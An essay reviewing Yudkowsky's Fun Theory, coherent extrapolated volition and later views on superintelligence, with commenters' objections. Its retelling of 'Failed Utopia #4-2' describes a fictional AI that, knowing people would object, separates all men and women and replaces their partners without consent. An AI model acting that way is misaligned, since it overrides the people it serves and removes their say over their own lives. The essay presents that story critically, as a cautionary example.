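The danger is greater when taking the option could ruin you. *Devil's Offers* uses the example of the Golden Oecumene, a society in a series of novels by John C. Wright that forbids no peaceful activity. AIs there will edit your brain on request, and if you destroy your own judgement in a moment of foolishness, nobody may cure you against your will. Yudkowsky objects that this would require people to be perfectly strong-willed for their whole lives. When he was younger, he thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He later decided he had believed this partly because it was easy to get others to accept.

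Yudkowsky would let people harm themselves through powers they had developed themselves, hoping that anyone clever enough to acquire such a power would be clever enough not to misuse it. The more dangerous the act, the less outside help people should get. To alter your own brain, you might have to study neuroscience and build the equipment yourself. For the most dangerous acts, he suggests an AI might even ban standard textbooks, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves. This would also let everyone enjoy making a major discovery.

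Commenters doubted that the locks would keep out the right people. One, evidently Robin Hanson, said that the ability to recreate a power from scratch was not a particularly strong sign that someone would use it well. Another pointed out that changing a brain is easier than working out how to fix one that has gone wrong.

Others preferred to let people restrain themselves. In Wright's novels, you can sign a contract that authorizes somebody to keep you away from addictions and harmful mental alterations, by force if necessary. One moment of good judgement could then protect you from many later moments of weakness. Someone replied that you could also cancel the contract in a weak moment, so cancelling would need a delay or some other obstacle. You would still be choosing the restriction yourself, which is an advantage over having an AI choose it for you.

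Yudkowsky compares his locks to gravity. Gravity doesn't give people the option of floating into space and dying, and nobody considers this tyranny. You can build a spaceship if you study and work hard, but the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could make one in an hour from string and cardboard.

The comparison works for obstacles that are built into the world from the start and are the same for everyone, but not for the ban on textbooks. Gravity doesn't prevent people from telling each other how rockets work. If one person found out how to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, they could tell everybody, and the AI could stop the knowledge from spreading only by watching what people said and stepping in. This would be the kind of interference in individual lives that the stable rules were meant to avoid.

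Even fixed obstacles affect people unequally. A lock that takes one person a year to open might keep another out for life. As with the choice of rules, an AI with enough foresight could use the locks to decide who gained which powers, unless it based each lock's difficulty only on how dangerous the restricted act was.

### A utopia with 107 precautions

*Failed Utopia #4-2*, a short story from January 2009, shows how a future can pass many of these checks and still be terrible. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell, young again, with a missing fingertip grown back. Beside him is the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who says she was born five minutes ago. A withered figure appears and says it is an AI whose programmer wanted people to be happy. The programmer had given it 107 precautions, including one against ever wanting to tamper with human minds.

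The AI has concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible without changes to their minds. It has therefore sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for each. Stephen will not see his wife or daughter for a long time. The AI can predict every objection he will make and knows that people would not have wanted it to do this, but nobody programmed it to care. It shuts down once 90 per cent of humanity has asked for its death, but its changes to the world remain.

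The new world fits several of the Laws well. It has no industry, so people will have to rebuild science and technology for themselves. Guards in the air prevent lethal violence, and bodies heal from lesser injuries. Nobody has altered anyone's mind, and no superintelligence remains to overshadow people.

But the AI broke the law on made-to-order partners. Yudkowsky thinks dealing with other minds is among the most complex and valuable parts of life, and that replacing people with perfect partners simplifies life in the wrong way. He accepts that men and women want things from each other that don't match well, but he would nudge both sides until the problem became solvable rather than solve it instantly by magic. The AI also broke the law that people should make their own destinies, because it ended Stephen's marriage without asking him.

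The story is also a warning about stable rules. After the AI shuts down, it can't meddle, and nobody can pray to it. The world runs on the arrangements it left behind, which it chose badly. If it had stayed and been willing to listen, people might have persuaded it to undo them.

Some readers liked this world, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. In *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, a later reader complained that the story seemed to assume that everyone was heterosexual and that men had no use for women except romance. The commenter said that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who were girls. A defender replied that the AI's plan was supposed to be wrong. The complaint still identifies a harm that is not addressed in the story, since the AI separated friends and colleagues as well as couples.

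### One person's tastes

In the story, the programmer's list fails because it leaves things out. The 31 laws are also one person's list, and Alicorn (2012) objected in *Local Ordinances of Fun* that they reflect Yudkowsky's tastes. She responded to the law that the future should hold pleasant surprises with only a long scream. She wanted to play the flute now and put off learning to whittle one until "century seventeen". She also thought Yudkowsky had overlooked what people do for each other, since even our ancestors ate food others had gathered.

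One reply was that she was unusual. AdeleneDawner answered that people who are unusual in some way are not rare, so each law might make somebody scream. Others shared her dislike of arranged surprises. Yudkowsky had imagined one world where everyone openly discusses the abilities that come with age and another where older people keep some of them secret. The secretive world seemed more alive to him. Richard Kennaway chose the open one, because real life already contains enough surprises without artificial ones. TheOtherDave compared keeping people ignorant so they would enjoy learning to keeping them ill so they would appreciate health.

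Some of the disagreement came from misreading. Alicorn did not want to live on a baking savanna, but Robert Miles pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked only for something more like a savanna than a windowless office. Her dislike of surprises also turned out to be narrower than it first appeared. She disliked being unable to find something out, but she was happy to come across unexpected blueberries at a farmers' market, because she could look around the market whenever she wanted.

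This suggests a compromise in which all information is available and people who like surprises don't look. But if Yudkowsky is right about the visible corridor, an answer always within reach would spoil the surprise for them. Will Sawin suggested that the rules could differ between individuals without their choosing them. That might suit more people, but it would give up the principle that the rules are the same for everyone.

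Alicorn raised another problem with the comparison to gravity. If the world denies people something they want, they will know that somebody designed it that way, unless the designers deceive them. People put up with gravity partly because nobody chose it, and they might resent an equally fixed rule if they knew it was based on a programmer's theory of fun.

Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody should give an AI these laws to enforce. He thought that any simple set of rules would draw complaints like hers, and that the series was useful because it trains readers to notice what is wrong with a proposed utopia. Yudkowsky had not claimed to have a complete design. He ended the laws by leaving "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" as an exercise for the reader, "at least for now". Letting different people live under different rules would not complete the design, because something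 would still have to decide which rules applied to whom, as the commenter Pavitra pointed out.

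## Deciding who may set the rules: coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky did not think that he or any other programmer should make that decision. More than four years before the Fun Theory series, he proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) that an AI should work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that.

### Fred and the genie

The proposal depends on the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

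A friend could still help Fred in several ways. The friend could tell him the truth, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. The friend could also let him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. Knowing that Fred wants the diamond isn't enough to know which of these he would prefer. Yudkowsky returned to that question in *Free to Optimize*.

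A genie that grants wishes exactly as spoken is dangerous for the same reason. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds one to lock the bottle away, unless the genie pays attention to volition and not just decisions. A genie that only gave warnings would not be safe either, because Fred might tell it to stop arguing and grant a fatal wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him.

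Yudkowsky does not want people to treat one another this way, because they are bad at predicting what others would come to want and too eager to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Letting an AI go further makes sense only if it predicts people much better than they predict each other and has no tendency to meddle.

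The gap between decision and volition can also be much wider. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he is asked how to program a Friendly AI. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognize the person who gave it. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

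### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where people's wishes, improved in this way, agree.

Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the diamond. If you thought faster, you would find better ways to get what you want. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

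Volition depends partly on what we would want if we were closer to the people we wish we were. This matters when someone has desires they reject. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

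Growing up farther together means that the AI should model how people would influence one another, rather than what each would conclude alone.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave people's options open. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual errors. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since enemies want opposite things, whereas the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. This is a hopeful guess. If humanity's wishes turned out not to be coherent, he would want the project to fail safely rather than force an answer.

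Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's future selves to forbid something than to demand it. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now.

### Keeping the rules out of the first code

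The 2004 paper already contains the idea of stable background rules. Yudkowsky thought that if CEV ended up running the world, it should choose a small set of universal rules rather than optimize every detail of individual lives. People should be able to understand the rules well enough to predict and use them, and to learn them all in a reasonable time. He meant regularities that seem like part of nature, not laws that a court enforces. Under the present rules, people grow old, weaken and die, and he would like the opposite.

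These properties describe what he calls a Nice Place to Live, the world people would inhabit. He separates it from the initial dynamic, the procedure programmers first give the AI, which only has to find out what people would choose. The initial dynamic might then replace itself with a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all. Yudkowsky admits that he confused the two when he first wrote the paper and took two days to notice.

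Yudkowsky gives seven reasons for leaving the rules out of the initial dynamic. They would make it more complicated to build. They are guesses, so they might be wrong, and they are only a means to an end. They matter only if humanity wants to live in a world that its CEV runs. A decent initial dynamic should be able to work them out itself. Removing them once they are part of the structure is harder than adding them later. Finally, they are too much fun to speculate about.

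Background rules are supposed to be stable, so the difficulty of removing them is an especially good reason for caution. If the programmers chose badly, people might have to live with the mistake forever. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument against an AI that starts by granting each person's wishes separately. Humanity could decide together to adopt that system, but if the AI started with it, people would have no way to redesign how their wishes interact, so the programmers would have to get that right on the first try.

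Relying on the initial dynamic to work out the rules is riskier than writing them into the code. Leaving them out does no harm if the dynamic is good enough, but if it is slightly wrong, nothing else in the code protects people from an AI that meddles.

Yudkowsky also thought that any list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. He illustrates this by imagining human values as a sum of components:

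U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

A programmer who writes ten commandments might give the AI rough copies of the first ten components. The AI would then act on the errors in those copies and ignore the other 235. Even 31 perfect laws would leave out 214 components. As Yudkowsky says, human minds don't really work by adding up such functions, but the example explains why he would not program Fun Theory into an AI even if he thought every law was right.

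### An AI that vanishes

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky mentioned a superintelligence acting as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system, which he called the Sysop Scenario. In a 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, he said that nobody would program an AI to be a Sysop, because a Friendly superintelligence would decide for itself whether that was the best way to help.

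Yudkowsky gave a gentler version in *What I Think, If Not Why*, published on 11 December 2008, six days before the Fun Theory series began. He pictures a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishes when people no longer need it. He says he is strongly individualistic and his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He adds that people are happier when they steer their own lives.

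He then says that this is only the thought of a human mind, and that he is "barred from programming any such consideration directly" into a Friendly AI. He says programmers should not give an AI their personal values, whether those are libertarianism, socialism or making people happy, and he calls this the first, middle and last thing he says about Friendly AI.

An AI that vanished could not make exceptions to its rules or hold power over people afterwards, which would answer part of Sparrow's objection. But the rules would have to work without it, and in *Failed Utopia #4-2* they did not. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that the AI could withdraw more gradually. CEV would give humanity time to grow up, and direct voting would replace it once people's decisions matched what they would want on reflection.

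### Is it fair to choose for everyone?

*What I Think, If Not Why* was a reply to Robin Hanson, who had described Yudkowsky's plan as creating a God to rule everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the description fit his scenario only if the present fact of ageing and death counted as a malevolent God. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the argument that followed in the comments.

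Hanson said that a preference is still yours however indirectly you express it. You can love Suzy, or kind and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. Likewise, an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes follows its programmer's preference for that procedure. Hanson granted that this preference might be superior, but many people would not be grateful and would see the attempt to build such an AI as an act of war.

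Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to carry out everyone's considered wishes because he was trying to be fair, not because he had a taste for it, as he did for cookies. He argued that a person who voluntarily divides a pie into three shares is not on the same moral level as one who takes it all, even though both act on their own values. He said Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington just a tyrant who wanted democracy. One commenter thought this a poor example, because Washington had fought a violent war of secession and later crushed a rebellion by farmers.

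The 2004 paper contains a better argument for fairness. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would want them to consider what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than write in their own values. They would want the same from him, so he follows that advice himself.

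This is a good reason to prefer CEV to a programmer's list of principles, but it doesn't make CEV neutral. Three people can divide a pie equally without much argument about what "equally" means, but programmers of CEV would have to decide whose minds to include, how far to extrapolate them and how to weigh a strong minority against a weak majority. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different final answers, and writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The procedure also doesn't require anyone's actual consent. If someone refuses to take part today, the AI might treat the refusal as a mistake they would correct if they knew more.

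Four days after the first exchange, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would think very carefully and decide whom to ask for advice. When Yudkowsky pressed him, Hanson said he had not meant to express dissatisfaction with the plan and that he approved of someone working on it. They still disagreed about how much attention the scenario deserved. Hanson thought it unlikely and worried that it would distract people from other problems.

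Hanson's answer is fairly close to CEV, which also involves thinking carefully and consulting people before acting. The main difference is that Hanson would choose his own advisers, whereas Yudkowsky would consult everyone.

### If humanity wants a meddling AI

Consulting everyone could produce a world that is bad by the standards of Fun Theory. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a meddling AI that answers prayers and rescues everyone from every mistake, CEV would give them one. Yudkowsky could still think this was wrong, because he does not believe that CEV has any moral authority. But he would not be entitled to prevent it by writing his own preference into the initial dynamic.

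Yudkowsky acknowledges that the result could be much worse. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people would care about kindness even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might then let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, since this would not hurt the people voting for it. They might also exclude the 20 per cent from any further say.

When a questioner objected that some rights should not depend on a majority, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them. He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights for itself. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote ten rights into the code.

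Yudkowsky considers a possible safeguard called a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. The judge could stop the AI but not change its plans. Even this power gives some control over the outcome if people can keep trying new procedures until they like the result. Yudkowsky would therefore allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Sixteen attempts would give 4 bits.

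The judge would have a hard job because a better world would disturb us, as Yudkowsky also argued in *Eutopia is Scary*. In the 2004 paper, he imagines an American from 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages. So the judge could not reject a future just because it was horrifying.

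A judge who believed in Fun Theory would do better to reject only clear disasters, such as the torture of innocent beings. A world where people were content with an AI that helped them too much would probably not be a clear disaster, though the judge might want to reject any world with a meddling AI. Rejecting every future that broke one of the 31 laws would indirectly impose the programmers' values.

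Fun Theory could be more useful earlier, as a test of the procedure. If the AI reported that humanity wanted endless repetition of one pleasant moment, that would be a good reason to look for a bug, though not proof of one, because Fun Theory might be wrong about what people want.

Fun Theory works best as a motive, since it can make the future seem worth having even if many of its details are wrong. It is less reliable as a prediction of what CEV would choose, since readers such as Alicorn disagreed with parts of it. Yudkowsky tried to discourage such predictions in 2004 by announcing that anyone who wanted to argue about CEV's output on his mailing list, SL4, would have to donate to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a permanent pass.

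In August 2025, LessWrong users debated whether CEV would be good for people even if it worked. Critics argued that conflicts over values help give life meaning, and that an AI might take this away by extrapolating everyone's wishes and settling the conflicts for them. One defender quoted the passage about gravity from *Free to Optimize*, reading it as a limit on what an AI should do rather than a goal to maximize. The defender added that CEV would act only where people's wishes agreed, and that people could still resolve their own disputes.

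The defender was right about Yudkowsky's hopes, but CEV itself does not guarantee that limit. People would keep their disputes only if humanity turned out to want that.

### Yudkowsky's later views

Yudkowsky came to think CEV was the wrong goal for a first AI. On Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, he suggested that a project might agree on CEV for its second AI, after building a first one that carried out limited tasks. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that CEV was far too complex to get right on the first try. He thought a more limited AI would have to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, though he doubted anybody was on course to manage this.

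In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) contrasts Yudkowsky's proposal for a global Sysop, made in about 2001, with his current call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

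His view of what a good outcome requires has changed less than this suggests. In 2004 he already thought that choosing an AI's goals was not the hardest part of the problem, and he compared arguing about them to planning a victory party before the battle. If nobody can make an AI pursue its designers' goals, it doesn't matter whether those goals are CEV, stable background rules or anything else.
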